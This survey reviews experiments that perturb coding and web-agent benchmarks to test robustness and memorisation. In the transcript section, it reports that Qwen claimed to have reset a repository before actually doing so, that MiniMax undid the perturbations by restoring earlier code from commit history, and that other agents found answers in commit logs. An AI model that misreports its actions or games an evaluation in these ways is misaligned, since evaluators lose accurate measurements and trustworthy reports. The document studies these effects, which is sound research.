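The sampler also doesn't search for rewrites that hurt a particular agent. Mahmud and colleagues therefore describe their results as lower bounds, since an adversary who used the agent's failures as feedback could cause larger drops. The results are not lower bounds for ordinary differences in coding style, though. Few programmers write `not not` or add methods that can't do anything, so a normal clean-up of the code could well cause a smaller drop.

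### Tasks, models and repeated runs

The experiment used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) collected 1,865 tasks for *SWE-Bench Pro* from 41 actively maintained repositories, with code in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. They published 731 tasks from 11 repositories and kept 858 from another 12 private to check later whether agents had become too specialized on the public ones. The remaining 276 come from the private code of 18 startups.

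Every Pro task requires a change of at least 10 lines, while 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need only one or two. Agents get a rewritten problem description and a list of requirements. Where the hidden tests expect particular class or function names, agents get those too, which should prevent failures like the one in the pylint task with `get_annotation`. To reduce contamination, Deng and colleagues restricted the public and held-out sets to repositories with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. They expect this requirement to keep the code out of commercial training data. The public code is still easy to download, so the protection depends on AI companies being cautious enough not to train on it.

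Mahmud and colleagues selected only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved. From Verified, they took one task for each combination of repository and difficulty. For Pro, they required each repository to have at least one Python file, because the transformations work only on Python. Starting from solved tasks leaves plenty of room for scores to fall, but the results provide little evidence about tasks at the limit of what the agents can do.

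Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B each ran in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Unlike mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode has separate tools for reading, searching and editing, and lets a main agent hand parts of the work to sub-agents. With two benchmarks, this made 16 configurations. In each one, the agent attempted every task 20 times in its canonical version and once on each of 20 variants, for a total of 17,280 runs.

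The canonical version has to be run repeatedly because an agent's score varies even when nothing changes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents on all 500 Verified tasks, ten times for each combination of model, harness and temperature (a setting for how randomly a model picks its words). The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, didn't make the scores more stable. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), they calculated that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of the benchmark and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Most of the drops in the rewriting experiment are in that range.

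Running the agent several times on each of fewer variants would also have given the right pass rate on average, but with less precision for the same money. Let p be the agent's chance of passing a particular variant, σ² the variance of p across variants, and ν the mean of p(1 − p), which is the average variance from the chance outcome of a single run. With R runs in total and K runs on each variant, the variance of the estimated pass rate is (Kσ² + ν)/R. For a fixed R, only the σ² part grows with K, because more runs per variant leave fewer variants. For example, suppose an agent passes half of a task's variants 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, so that σ² = 0.04 and ν = 0.17. One run on each of 20 variants gives a variance of 0.21/20, which is a standard deviation of about 10 points. Five runs on each of four variants give a variance of 0.37/20, or a standard deviation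 of about 14 points.

With only one run per variant, it's impossible to tell whether the agent failed because of that variant or by chance. Mahmud and colleagues could still have measured the average effect of each transformation, since each one should appear in roughly 1,850 of the 8,640 runs on variants. They report only the combined effect, so it's unclear whether, for example, the decoys did more harm than the rewritten loops.

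### Small drops and higher costs

The pass rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations and rose by less than one point in the other three. If rewriting had no effect, 13 or more drops out of 16 would occur only about 1% of the time. Rewriting therefore probably lowers the pass rate, but only slightly.

| Benchmark and harness | Canonical pass rate, average of four models | Average point drop | Largest point drop for one model |
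| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified, mini-SWE-agent | 89.1% | 1.3 | 2.7 (MiniMax) |
| Verified, OpenCode | 81.2% | 1.9 | 5.5 (Qwen) |
| Pro, mini-SWE-agent | 76.4% | 1.9 | 6.7 (Opus) |
| Pro, OpenCode | 79.3% | 3.7 | 4.2 (Kimi) |

In six configurations, the 95% confidence interval for the drop excludes zero. These intervals are probably a little too narrow, because the team calculated them by simulating new sets of runs from the observed pass rates, which treats a task that an agent solved 20 times out of 20 as one it can never fail. The intervals also don't show how much the result would change with tasks other than these 54. The 6.7-point drop is likely to be an overestimate because it is the largest of 16 noisy estimates.

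The rewriting left the models' ranking by pass rate unchanged in three of the four combinations of benchmark and harness. In the fourth, two models that had been 0.2 points apart swapped places.

The ranking by size of drop was much less stable. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent, the least of the four models, and 5.5 points in OpenCode, the most. MiniMax lost 2.7 points in mini-SWE-agent and 0.5 in OpenCode. In mini-SWE-agent, Opus lost 1.8 points on Verified and 6.7 on Pro, yet in OpenCode it lost the least of the four on Pro. Mahmud and colleagues call this a jagged robustness frontier and conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, harness and tasks, not of the model alone.

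Chance could account for much of the jaggedness. At a pass rate of 80%, the drop measured on 28 tasks with 20 runs per version can have a standard deviation of up to √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 560), or about 2.4 points. Most differences between models are smaller than that, so their order would change between experiments even if all the models were equally robust. The changes of about 5 points for Qwen and Opus are harder to attribute to chance, but they are the most extreme of many possible comparisons. The team also concludes that the simpler harness is more robust, because its average drop was 1.3 points against 1.9 on Verified and 1.9 against 3.7 on Pro. Neither gap is clearly larger than chance would produce.

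The extra cost is easier to detect. Among runs that solved the task, the cost on SWE-bench Verified rose in all eight configurations, by 4.0% (Opus in mini-SWE-agent) to 22.9% (MiniMax in OpenCode). The number of steps rose by at most 9.9%, so much of the extra cost came from more expensive steps, probably because the agents were reading longer files. On SWE-bench Pro, the cost rose by 8.8% to 12.6% in OpenCode and hardly at all in mini-SWE-agent.

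On the altered Verified tasks, Opus in mini-SWE-agent took about 20% fewer steps and wrote more than twice as much text per step. This looks suspicious because it took fewer steps on all 28 tasks, although some variants contain only a few changes, and the reduction on SWE-bench Pro was only about 1%. The team treats the shift as a response to the altered code, but such a uniform shift could also come from an unnoticed difference in how the team ran the two versions, such as a different model setting. In that case, the measured score drop for this configuration would be unreliable too.

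### Three tasks behind the largest drop

The 6.7-point drop for Opus in mini-SWE-agent is an average over 26 Pro tasks, and three of those tasks account for 69% of it. Opus's score fell by 50 points on one task from element-web and by 35 points on each of two tasks from Open Library, an online book catalogue. It fell by an average of 2.4 points on the other 23 tasks.

It is surprising to find the element-web task at the top. element-web is a chat program written mostly in TypeScript, and the transformations rewrite only Python, so the human fix is almost certainly in files that the sampler couldn't alter. A search might have turned up a decoy in one of the repository's few Python files, but it's hard to believe that this halved the agent's success. Without this task, the average drop is about 5.0 points.

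Even 20 runs per version are too few to measure a single task well, because its pass rate has to change by roughly 25 points before the confidence interval excludes zero. That happened in 14 of the 432 combinations of task, model and harness, and chance alone could produce that many at a 95% confidence level. The pass rate for one task from the plotting library seaborn rose by 55 points with MiniMax in OpenCode, which is larger than any task's drop. Two other tasks, from Ansible and qutebrowser, are better evidence that some tasks are especially sensitive, because their scores fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and harness.

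### A similar experiment on Java code

In his master's thesis, *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) found no significant drop in scores after metamorphic changes, which rewrite code without changing what it does. He ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 25 Java tasks, ten times per version. In the first set of variants, he renamed about 900 classes, methods and variables per task, using fitting names chosen by a language model. In the second set he also rewrote the control flow, and in the third he reordered the methods as well. Average scores differed from those on the canonical versions by between −0.3 and +2.6 points, while identical runs of the same task had a standard deviation of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex.

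However, his success score is the share of a task's tests that pass, and most tasks have between 100 and 400 tests. An agent can therefore score very high without fixing the bug, as long as it breaks nothing else. Mahmud and colleagues would count the same run as a failure. His experiment is a weak test of whether rewriting makes agents fail, and he says that it can't prove robustness. Both agents also read about 15% more lines of code when he applied all the changes, which fits the higher costs in the Python experiment, but the evidence for this increase is weak.

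### Agents that notice the changes

Mahmud and colleagues also read 20 transcripts of runs to see how agents dealt with the altered code. They deliberately picked unusual cases, such as tasks with large score drops and failures that a language model had linked to the transformations, so the transcripts give examples of agent behavior but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

The decoys sometimes worked as intended. Opus searched an Open Library repository for a keyword from the issue and got sidetracked by several dead strings that contained it. MiniMax avoided altered core files in qutebrowser and looked for the information elsewhere, which took longer.

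Other agents spent effort on the alterations. In qutebrowser, Opus worked out the values of the complicated always-true conditions and simplified them in its patch, though nobody had asked it to. Unnecessary edits like these can break something. When a test failed in pytest, a testing tool, Kimi blamed a split string near the failure rather than its own edit and submitted an incorrect patch.

Some agents undid the alterations. MiniMax found in qutebrowser's commit history that the latest commit had introduced the odd code, so it restored the earlier version before finishing its fix. Qwen claimed several times to have reset a repository of Matplotlib, a plotting library, before it actually did.

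An agent that restores the original code is solving the canonical task, so its run no longer measures the effect of rewriting. If agents did this in one run out of five and then performed as they do on the canonical version, a true drop of 5 points would be measured as 4. The underestimate would be largest for the agents best at noticing odd code.

The commit history could also help agents find the bug, which is why SchrodingerRepo hides its modifications. Here, the latest commit lists every file that the sampler changed, normally including those that need the fix, and the list is short when the drawn probabilities are low. Agents use such information when they can get it. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a scientific AI model, reports that its developers changed the official SWE-bench Pro environment because agents could find the correct answer in the commit logs.

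To make detection less likely, Mahmud and colleagues limited each decoy transformation to five keywords and ten files, apart from those that the human fix changes. They had seen agents reset the whole repository when it contained too many decoys. They based only these two settings on such observations and chose the others without trying alternatives, because each additional setting would have required 2,160 runs per model and harness.

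The limits reduce the problem but don't remove its cause, which is the record of the changes in the commit history. They also restrict the experiment to alterations that agents tend to accept as normal code. Removing the earlier history from both versions of each task would let the team use more decoys, because agents could no longer look up the original code or see which files had changed.

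## Coding tasks with casual requests, user edits or borrowed code style

Researchers have also altered coding tasks without changing the names in the repository. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) shortened the request to what a real user might type, and average pass rates fell by 6.4 points. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user put faulty code into the repository while the agent was working, and average pass rates fell by 7.7 points. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) rewrote code with patterns from real commits and tested agents that look for security holes, whose average pass rates fell by 12.4 points. Only this rewriting is meant to preserve the information the agent needs, as the short request leaves some out and the faulty code adds false information.

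### Requests as users write them

To find out how people write to coding agents, Kim and colleagues used *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of logged sessions that developers agreed to share. They took the first request of each session and removed text that a tool or another language model had produced, which left 718 requests for bug fixes or new features. In 88% of these, the user stated only the problem, occasionally with an extra such as a link. Only 7% of the issue texts in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro are that sparse.

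GPT-5.4 then sorted the sentences of each benchmark issue into categories. For bugs, the categories are the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the bug, the environment (such as package versions) and everything else. For new features, they are the feature, the motivation and everything else. GPT-5.4 also rewrote the text in the casual, commanding tone of real requests, but left code, error messages and file paths unchanged.

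The team filled in the environment category for 101 bugs, then kept only tasks with text in every category. A check by another model removed 22 more tasks, leaving 192 bugs and 189 features. In the main variant, about three-quarters of the requests contain only the problem statement, and the rest also include text from the "everything else" category. One complete request reads "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." The repository and the hidden tests stay the same.

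Seven models ran three times on each version in mini-SWE-agent, with at most 100 steps per task. All seven scored lower on the short requests, with drops ranging from 4.0 points (MiniMax M3, from 34.1% to 30.1%) to 8.0 points (DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 53.9% to 45.9%). The average relative drop was 13.6%. Scores fell by an average of 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 points on features. None of the seven was among the strongest coding models of the time, so these drops may not apply to stronger models.

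The ranking changed too, though this is weak evidence. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, but the models in second to fourth place had started within 1.0 point of each other. Kim and colleagues report that MiMo gained a significant 3.7 points relative to Qwen3.7 Plus, counting a task as solved if at least two of three runs solved it. The average pass rates give a gain of only 1.5 points, and MiMo and Qwen are one of 21 pairs the team could have compared.

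### Which missing information matters

The team also ran four of the models on intermediate versions of the bug reports, removing one category at a time. The table shows the effects averaged over these four models.

| Category | Real bug-fix requests that include it | Benchmark bug reports that include it | Effect of removing it (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything else | 26.9% | 47.8% | −1.8 |
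| Environment | 3.3% | 25.9% | +0.7 |
| Steps to reproduce | 8.9% | 66.9% | −0.8 |
| Desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% | −8.0 |

Only removing the desired behaviour made a clear difference, with a drop of at least 7 points for every model. For new features, removing the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but most of that came from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Casual tone alone had no consistent effect. With all the categories present, the average pass rate changed by 0.0 points for the rewritten bug reports and by −1.8 points for the feature requests, and none of the eight comparisons was significant. Chen and colleagues also found no significant effect from rewording issues.

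The score drop from leaving out the desired behaviour may exaggerate what real users lose. People often leave it out because it's obvious, as when someone reports a crash and wants the program not to crash. But the team selected tasks whose reports stated the desired behaviour, and the people who wrote them may have had good reason to include it. The selected tasks are also harder than the excluded ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of them in their original form, compared with 63.0% of the others.

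For SWE-Bench Pro, Kim and colleagues merged the list of requirements into the issue text before sorting the sentences, so removing the desired behaviour probably removes some of the requirements that the hidden tests check. An agent can then write a sensible fix and still fail those tests. A real user would see the wrong result and complain, but here the agent gets one request and no feedback.

### Why a vaguer request can't reveal memorization

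An agent that has never seen a task would also do worse when the request leaves out information the agent needs. For example, one RealSWE request is to fix an error in the documentation tool Sphinx, which rejects two glossary terms that differ only in capitalization. The request doesn't specify whether the glossary should keep both terms or merge them.

Suppose two fixes are equally sensible but the tests accept only one. An agent that can write either fix but has to guess which one the user wants passes half the time. If the full issue text specifies the fix, the same agent always passes. Its score is therefore 50 points lower on the casual request, for a reason unrelated to memorization.

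An agent that has memorized the actual fix would choose correctly both times, so memorization can make the drop smaller. This is a realistic possibility on SWE-bench Verified, since the models that Chen and colleagues questioned could recall some of the fixes. A model with a small drop on RealSWE may be good at working out what users want, or it may have memorized the fixes. Running the same experiment on post-release tasks would help to separate these explanations.

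### Faulty edits from a simulated user

Tan and colleagues studied how agents react when someone else changes the code they are working on. In the SWE-chat data, they found that users made such changes in 59.0% of sessions. Their experiment covers only an extreme case, in which the user's change is wrong and the user insists on it.

They used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each one, they compared the runs of three models to find the lines that matter for the repair. A separate agent based on GPT 5.5 then wrote a small edit near those lines. The edits change seven lines on average and look plausible, but rest on a mistaken idea of the task. For 150 tasks, they ran the tests and confirmed that the human fix works alone but fails when combined with the edit. For another 42, the edit doesn't solve the task, but the human fix no longer applies cleanly on top of it. For the remaining 8,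 they found no suitable edit and sent only messages.

When the agent reads or changes the targeted code, the software inserts the edit into the live repository. GPT-4o, playing the user, says that the change is correct and asks the agent to build on it. This can happen up to three times per run, with the same edit and a firmer message each time. The issue text, starting repository and tests are the same as in the canonical version, so the agent still has all the information it needs. But it has to notice that the new code contradicts the issue and be willing to overrule the user.

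In one Django task, a function that renames a record saves the new name to the default database even when the record is in another one. The fix is to pass the right database to the save call. The user's edit makes the function return early whenever the record is outside the default database. GLM 5.1 wrote the correct save call but left the early return above it, so the corrected line never runs for the databases in the bug report.

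### How much the edits cost

Nine models each attempted the 200 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, three times with the edits and three times without. The average pass rate was 7.7 points lower with the edits.

| Model | Canonical | With faulty edits | Point drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 1.8 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | 1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | 13.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | 9.5 |
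| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | 11.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | 4.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | 16.5 |

With 600 runs per version, chance alone gives these drops a standard deviation of up to about 2.5 points, so the drops for Opus and GPT 5.5 could be noise, but the largest drops are too big for that. GPT 5.5 may also have had an advantage because an agent built on the same model wrote the edits.

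To check whether any outside change would disrupt the agents, Tan and colleagues gave seven of the models a helpful edit, a small step towards the correct fix that doesn't solve the task. These models' scores changed by an average of −0.1 points, compared with −7.2 with faulty edits. The comparison is imperfect because the helpful edit arrived only once, after the agent had already changed the code in question. But in a smaller test, a single faulty edit still lowered MiniMax M2.7's score by 12.0 points, so the number of interruptions can't explain its loss.

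The team also looked at 526 runs that failed with the faulty edits although the model had solved the same task without them. GPT 5.5 classified these failures. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting behaviour was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent replaced it with something else that was wrong, and in 11.6% it corrected only part of the problem. The figures differ a lot by model. For Opus, only 17.2% of such failures kept the conflict.

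An agent that keeps the user's code may be following instructions rather than misunderstanding the problem. The simulated user, played by GPT-4o, explicitly asks the agent to keep the code and is instructed not to apologize or express doubt, so the agent can't talk the user out of the mistake. An agent that respects the request and explains the problem gets no credit. Obedience doesn't fully explain the lower scores, though, because they also fell when the edits came without any message. In a single run per condition, MiniMax M2.7 lost 9.5 points from these unannounced edits and GPT 5.5 lost 1.0.

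In another Django task, the setup led Opus to treat the user's messages as a prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker has planted in text the agent reads. It ignored them and wrote the correct fix, but left in the code that came with them. The final file contained the fix followed by three copies of the user's block, and the tests failed. An agent that could tell the messages came from its user might have behaved differently.

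A drop here is also weak evidence of memorization. In most of the tasks, the human fix fails as long as the user's edit remains, so an agent that recites the fix from memory fails, and so does one that works it out without checking the surrounding code.

### Rewriting patterns from real commits

The random rewrites of Mahmud and colleagues include code that few programmers would write. Zhu and colleagues took their changes from real development work and tried them on *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. Zhu and colleagues used the hardest setting, in which the agent gets the code but no description of the flaw.

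The team narrowed about 700,000 commits down to 2,047 in C and C++. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, described the editing patterns in each commit in general terms, for example moving repeated statements into a shared function. The team grouped the descriptions into 48 patterns and used the 21 most common. The same model then applied a pattern to a CyberGym project. The team rebuilt the result, ran the project's own tests, and checked that the known input still triggered the vulnerability.

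The goal and the program's tested behaviour therefore stay fixed, and the change is meant to preserve information. It may still make the task harder for everyone, because some patterns add safety checks that could block other inputs that used to trigger the same flaw, leaving fewer correct answers.

Across six combinations of model and harness, the average success rate fell from 32.8% to 20.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness fell from 63.3% to 36.8%. With four times the budget, it still scored 19.8 points below its score on the original code. In 80% of a sample of 109 failed runs, the agent submitted an input that triggered nothing, rather than running out of budget.

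Zhu and colleagues also tried six artificial changes on GPT-5.6 Sol, and its success rate fell only to 49.7% on average. Reformatting the code did not lower the rate, but renaming identifiers lowered it to 23.3%, below the result for any of the 21 natural patterns. The claim that natural changes are more confusing than artificial ones therefore holds on average but not for renaming.

The choice of tasks probably inflates the drops, because Zhu and colleagues kept only those that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent finds a given flaw 80% of the time in half of a program's possible versions and 20% of the time in the other half. An original that the agent has solved once then has an 80% chance of being in the easier half. On a new attempt, the agent solves 68% of the selected originals (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) but only 50% of randomly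 altered versions. The score falls by 18 points even though the alterations make the code no harder on average.

One of the team's own experiments fits this explanation. On four tasks, they applied four of the patterns in reverse, for example by copying a shared function back into the places that use it. All four reversed patterns lowered the success rate, from 50.0% to between 0.0% and 33.3%, although reversing a pattern that makes code harder to analyse should often make the code easier to analyse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the edit matters more than its direction, but the way the originals were selected would produce the same result.

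Selection may not explain the whole drop. Mahmud and colleagues also chose tasks that one of their models had solved, and found average drops of only about 2 points. However, bug fixing may depend less on code layout. Selecting each task by the agent's success on a randomly chosen version, rather than always the original, would remove the selection bias.

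## Web benchmarks with faults, altered pages and altered controls

Researchers have altered the websites used to test web agents in three main ways. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) makes pages fail to load by placing a program between the browser and the site, and GPT-4o's pass rate on one benchmark fell from 42% to 2%. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the sites themselves, and average scores fell by 4 to 28 points, depending on the change. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) swaps single controls, such as a calendar, for others that do the same job, but does not yet report how much this lowers scores. How to interpret a drop depends on whether a person would find the altered site as easy to use as the original.

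### Faults injected by a proxy

Kara and colleagues routed the browser's traffic through mitmproxy, an open-source program that holds one encrypted connection to the browser and another to the website's server. It can decrypt a reply from the server, change it and encrypt it again before passing it on. The browser accepts the altered reply because the team installed the program's certificate on the agent's machine. The code of the agent and the benchmark stays the same, apart from a setting that sends the browser's traffic through the proxy. The server and its data also stay the same, so the method works even on live websites that the researchers don't control.

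A script selects which replies to change. It can select them by web address and by occurrence, such as the first time the agent opens a page, every third time, or a few random times per task. The agent can recover by reloading the page if only the first reply fails, but the task is impossible if every reply fails.

Kara and colleagues tested three faults. For a network error, the proxy waits ten seconds and then shows an error page instead of the real one. For a server error, it returns the standard error code 500. For a JavaScript delay, it holds back the page's scripts for ten seconds, so some images or buttons look broken or don't respond. They expected an agent to handle all three as a person would, by refreshing the page.

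The experiments ran GPT-4o on 660 WebArena tasks (all but the map tasks), all 112 REAL tasks (on copies of sites such as Amazon and Uber) and all 643 WebVoyager tasks (on 15 live websites). Each benchmark had its own harness. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its pass rates are now only of historical interest.

| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy without faults | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42% |
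| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Network error, with instruction to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Server error, with instruction to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41% |

The JavaScript delay mostly tested the software that controls the browser. The WebArena and REAL agents use the Playwright library, and their scores fell noticeably once delays exceeded 5 seconds. The WebVoyager agent uses Selenium, and its score fell only when delays exceeded 30 seconds. The main experiment's 10-second delay lies between these two thresholds. WebVoyager's live sites also load many more scripts, so delaying a few of them had almost no effect.

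### What one instruction recovered

The instruction in the table begins "Refresh the page when you encounter a transient error." It then gives examples of such errors and tells the agent to reload the page instead of going to Google. On WebVoyager, the instruction raised the score under network errors from 2% to 41%, one point below the score without faults.

GPT-4o could evidently do these tasks and get past the fault, so the 40-point drop is weak evidence of how well it can use websites. The drop is so large because the fault comes first, and an agent that doesn't get past it fails the run, however easy the rest of the task is.

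Suppose a share g of runs gets past the fault, and those runs then succeed as often as usual. The pass rate falls from p to g × p, so the relative drop is 1 − g. On WebVoyager, g was about 5% without the instruction (2/42) and 98% with it (41/42). On WebArena, g was 30% without the instruction and 57% with it. The relative drop is the better measure for this kind of variant because the point drop also depends on p. With g at 30%, an agent that normally passes 12.4% of tasks loses about 9 points, while one that normally passes 80% loses 56, although both get past the fault equally often.

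Some of the WebVoyager drop also came from the harness, which tells the agent to go to Google when it meets an error. After a server error, the agent could often continue from Google, which may be why it still passed 30% of tasks. Kara and colleagues suggest that under network errors, the model may have concluded that it couldn't reach Google either and reported the task as impossible. But the agent averaged 24.4 actions per task, up from 17.1 without faults and close to the limit of 30, which looks more like long, unsuccessful attempts to find another way. The new instruction overrides the harness's advice, so it removes an obstacle as well as adding a hint.

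The instruction didn't help under network errors on REAL, where the agent solved four tasks with it and five without it. The agent no longer gave up early, and its average number of actions rose from 6.3 to 19.0. It may have used up its 25 allowed actions on reloading, or the errors may have kept coming back. On WebArena, the agent still stopped after about half the usual number of actions, even with the instruction. One sentence in the prompt can't be relied on to fix a large drop. But a large drop can come from one missing habit, so it's worth checking for that before drawing conclusions about ability. The same applies to customer-service agents whose tools fail.

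Kara and colleagues didn't test people. Most people would refresh a page that fails to load and then find the task as easy as before, except for the wait. The delayed scripts are a little harder to deal with, because the page seems to have loaded but some of its buttons don't work.

### Altered pages and altered rules for clicking

Bai and colleagues wrote their own tasks rather than adapting an existing benchmark, then used an automated pipeline to generate ten websites to match, including a shop, an email service, a calendar and a ride-hailing service. They checked the sites by hand and made small corrections. The 149 tasks on the unaltered sites are the canonical versions, and each task also runs under six perturbations.

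Two of these change how a page looks or how its code is written. Chaos resizes text and rotates or moves elements. Noise keeps the page's appearance but changes its DOM, the tree of elements from which the browser builds the page. It splits words into fragments, adds hidden or decoy elements, alters attributes and lightly encodes text.

The other four affect what happens when the agent acts. In Failure, each click or text entry has a 35% chance of doing nothing. In Pop-Up, windows interrupt the task, and the agent has to deal with them before continuing. In Remap, some buttons and links need a double click, and a single click only selects them. RemapE makes the same change but adds text to the page explaining it.

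The evaluation covered eight models from 2025. At each step, the agent received the page's HTML, the current and two previous screenshots, and a list of its earlier actions. Scripts checked whether the agent had reached certain milestones in each task, such as opening the right page or filling in a form correctly. Scores are the share of milestones reached, so they aren't directly comparable with ordinary pass rates.

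| Condition | Average of eight models | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | o4-mini | Actions per task, agents (average) | Actions per task, people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 53.9% | 55.5% | 55.0% | 61.4% | 62 | 7.0 |
| Noise | 49.8% | 49.6% | 51.5% | 57.9% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Failure | 46.1% | 45.5% | 47.7% | 54.0% | 67 | 10.3 |
| Chaos | 45.8% | 49.1% | 41.6% | 54.8% | 64 | 7.0 |
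| Pop-Up | 43.0% | 39.8% | 42.3% | 50.3% | 73 | 9.7 |
| RemapE | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.0% | 38.3% | 87 | 7.8 |
| Remap | 26.2% | 23.4% | 28.9% | 33.7% | 91 | 7.7 |

The other five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.6V and Qwen3-VL-235B. They scored between 43.0% and 59.3% on the unaltered sites, and each model's score fell most under Remap.

The participants, computer science graduate students, passed every checkpoint in every condition. Bai and colleagues conclude that the perturbations don't make the tasks fundamentally harder. The perfect scores show that all tasks remain solvable, but not whether they became slightly harder. The number of actions is a more sensitive measure. Participants needed exactly as many under Noise and Chaos as on the unaltered sites, so these two conditions seem as easy as the originals. They needed about 10% more under Remap and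 39% more under Pop-Up.

Under Failure, people needed 47% more actions, which is roughly what you'd expect if they repeated each action that didn't work. When 35% of actions fail, each one takes an average of 1/0.65, or about 1.54, attempts, so seven actions take about 10.8. The only added difficulty is noticing the failures.

The double-click rule did by far the most damage. Agents tended to repeat the same click, in one run 92 times in a row. More than 96% of runs under Remap and RemapE contained at least one immediate repetition, compared with 58% on the unaltered sites. This may exaggerate how badly agents adapt, because a browser recognizes a double click only if the second click follows within a fraction of a second. An impatient person who clicks again quickly would trigger it by accident, but an agent that waits for the model's next decision between clicks has to request a double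 click explicitly. Even so, the written instructions in RemapE raised the average score by only 5 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most from them, about 10 points each.

It's reasonable for an agent to assume that one click opens a link, because that is true almost everywhere. The drop under Remap is therefore weak evidence about performance on ordinary websites, like the drop that SchrodingerRepo causes by hiding Django's usual names. But the Remap drop does show that agents can lose half their score on a perturbed variant without any contamination, because the sites and tasks are new and the benchmark appeared in April 2026, after the release of all eight models.

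The agents also did badly on the unaltered sites, averaging 62 actions on tasks that took people seven. The limit was 100 actions, so many runs had few left for extra steps. Some of the drop under Pop-Up and Remap may come from running out of actions, and a more efficient agent might show a smaller drop.

### Shuffled labels in the page code

Noise mixes several changes to the page code, so its 4-point drop doesn't show which of them matter. *SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower change on the 812 WebArena tasks. Programmers give page elements labels such as `id="search-box"` or `class="price"`, which visitors never see. *SCAFFOLD* shuffled these labels at random each time a page loaded. Separate runs added a random delay of up to three seconds before every action, or repeated the original test seven days later.

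SCAFFOLD is an agent that turns its successful runs into short reusable scripts, such as one that searches a shop and filters the results. He et al. compared it with SkillWeaver and SkillRL, two other agents that collect such scripts. All three used the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives average pass rates over three runs.

| Agent | Original | Random delay | Shuffled labels | Seven days later |
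| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkillWeaver | 29.1% | 25.3% | 24.7% | 26.5% |
| SkillRL | 31.6% | 28.0% | 27.6% | 28.9% |
| SCAFFOLD | 42.7% | 40.9% | 40.6% | 41.4% |

The last column shows that scores can fall even when nobody deliberately changes anything. All three fell, by 1.3 to 2.7 points, although WebArena's data are fixed and the sites should have been almost identical a week later. With three runs per score and a standard deviation of at most 1.0 between runs, chance alone would give the difference between two averages a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points, so the larger falls are probably not chance. Earlier runs may have caused them by leaving changes on the sites.

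If the same unknown cause also affected the other tests, it accounts for more than half of the apparent effect of shuffling. Subtracting it leaves an effect of 1.8 points for SkillWeaver, 1.3 for SkillRL and 0.8 for SCAFFOLD. It might also explain most of the effect of the delay, since waiting before an action gives the page more time to load.

Another of the team's experiments gave a much clearer result. SCAFFOLD's scripts normally describe an element in words, such as "the search field", and a small model finds it on the current page. A version whose scripts instead used stored addresses, which point to an element by its position or labels in the page code, scored 41.2% on the original sites and 33.5% with shuffled labels, a drop of 7.7 points. A combined version that tried the stored address first and used the small model only if that failed scored 42.5% and 40.1%, a drop of 2.4 points.

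This is literal memorization, but in the agent's scripts rather than the model. The scripts recorded surface details of the site on earlier visits and failed when those details changed. The combined version suggests that this does little harm if the agent can still navigate the site without the recorded details. A person wouldn't notice the shuffling as long as the site's appearance and functions don't depend on the shuffled labels. He et al. describe these labels as non-functional, but websites often use `class` to control colours and layout, so anyone repeating the test should check that the pages still look right.

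### One control swapped for another

Even in StressWeb, a single perturbation changes many elements of a page at once. In other benchmarks, configuration files set the look and content of whole apps. Emelyanov and colleagues built six imitation Russian-language websites, including a marketplace, a train ticket service and a hotel search, to measure the effect of a single control. A setting determines which version of a control appears on the page.

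In one pair, the agent has to find a train from Moscow to St Petersburg on 4 October 2026 and put an economy ticket in the basket. It clicks the day in a popup calendar in the canonical version, while in the variant it types the date into the browser's built-in date field, in the numeric format the field requires. Both versions have the same instruction and success conditions.

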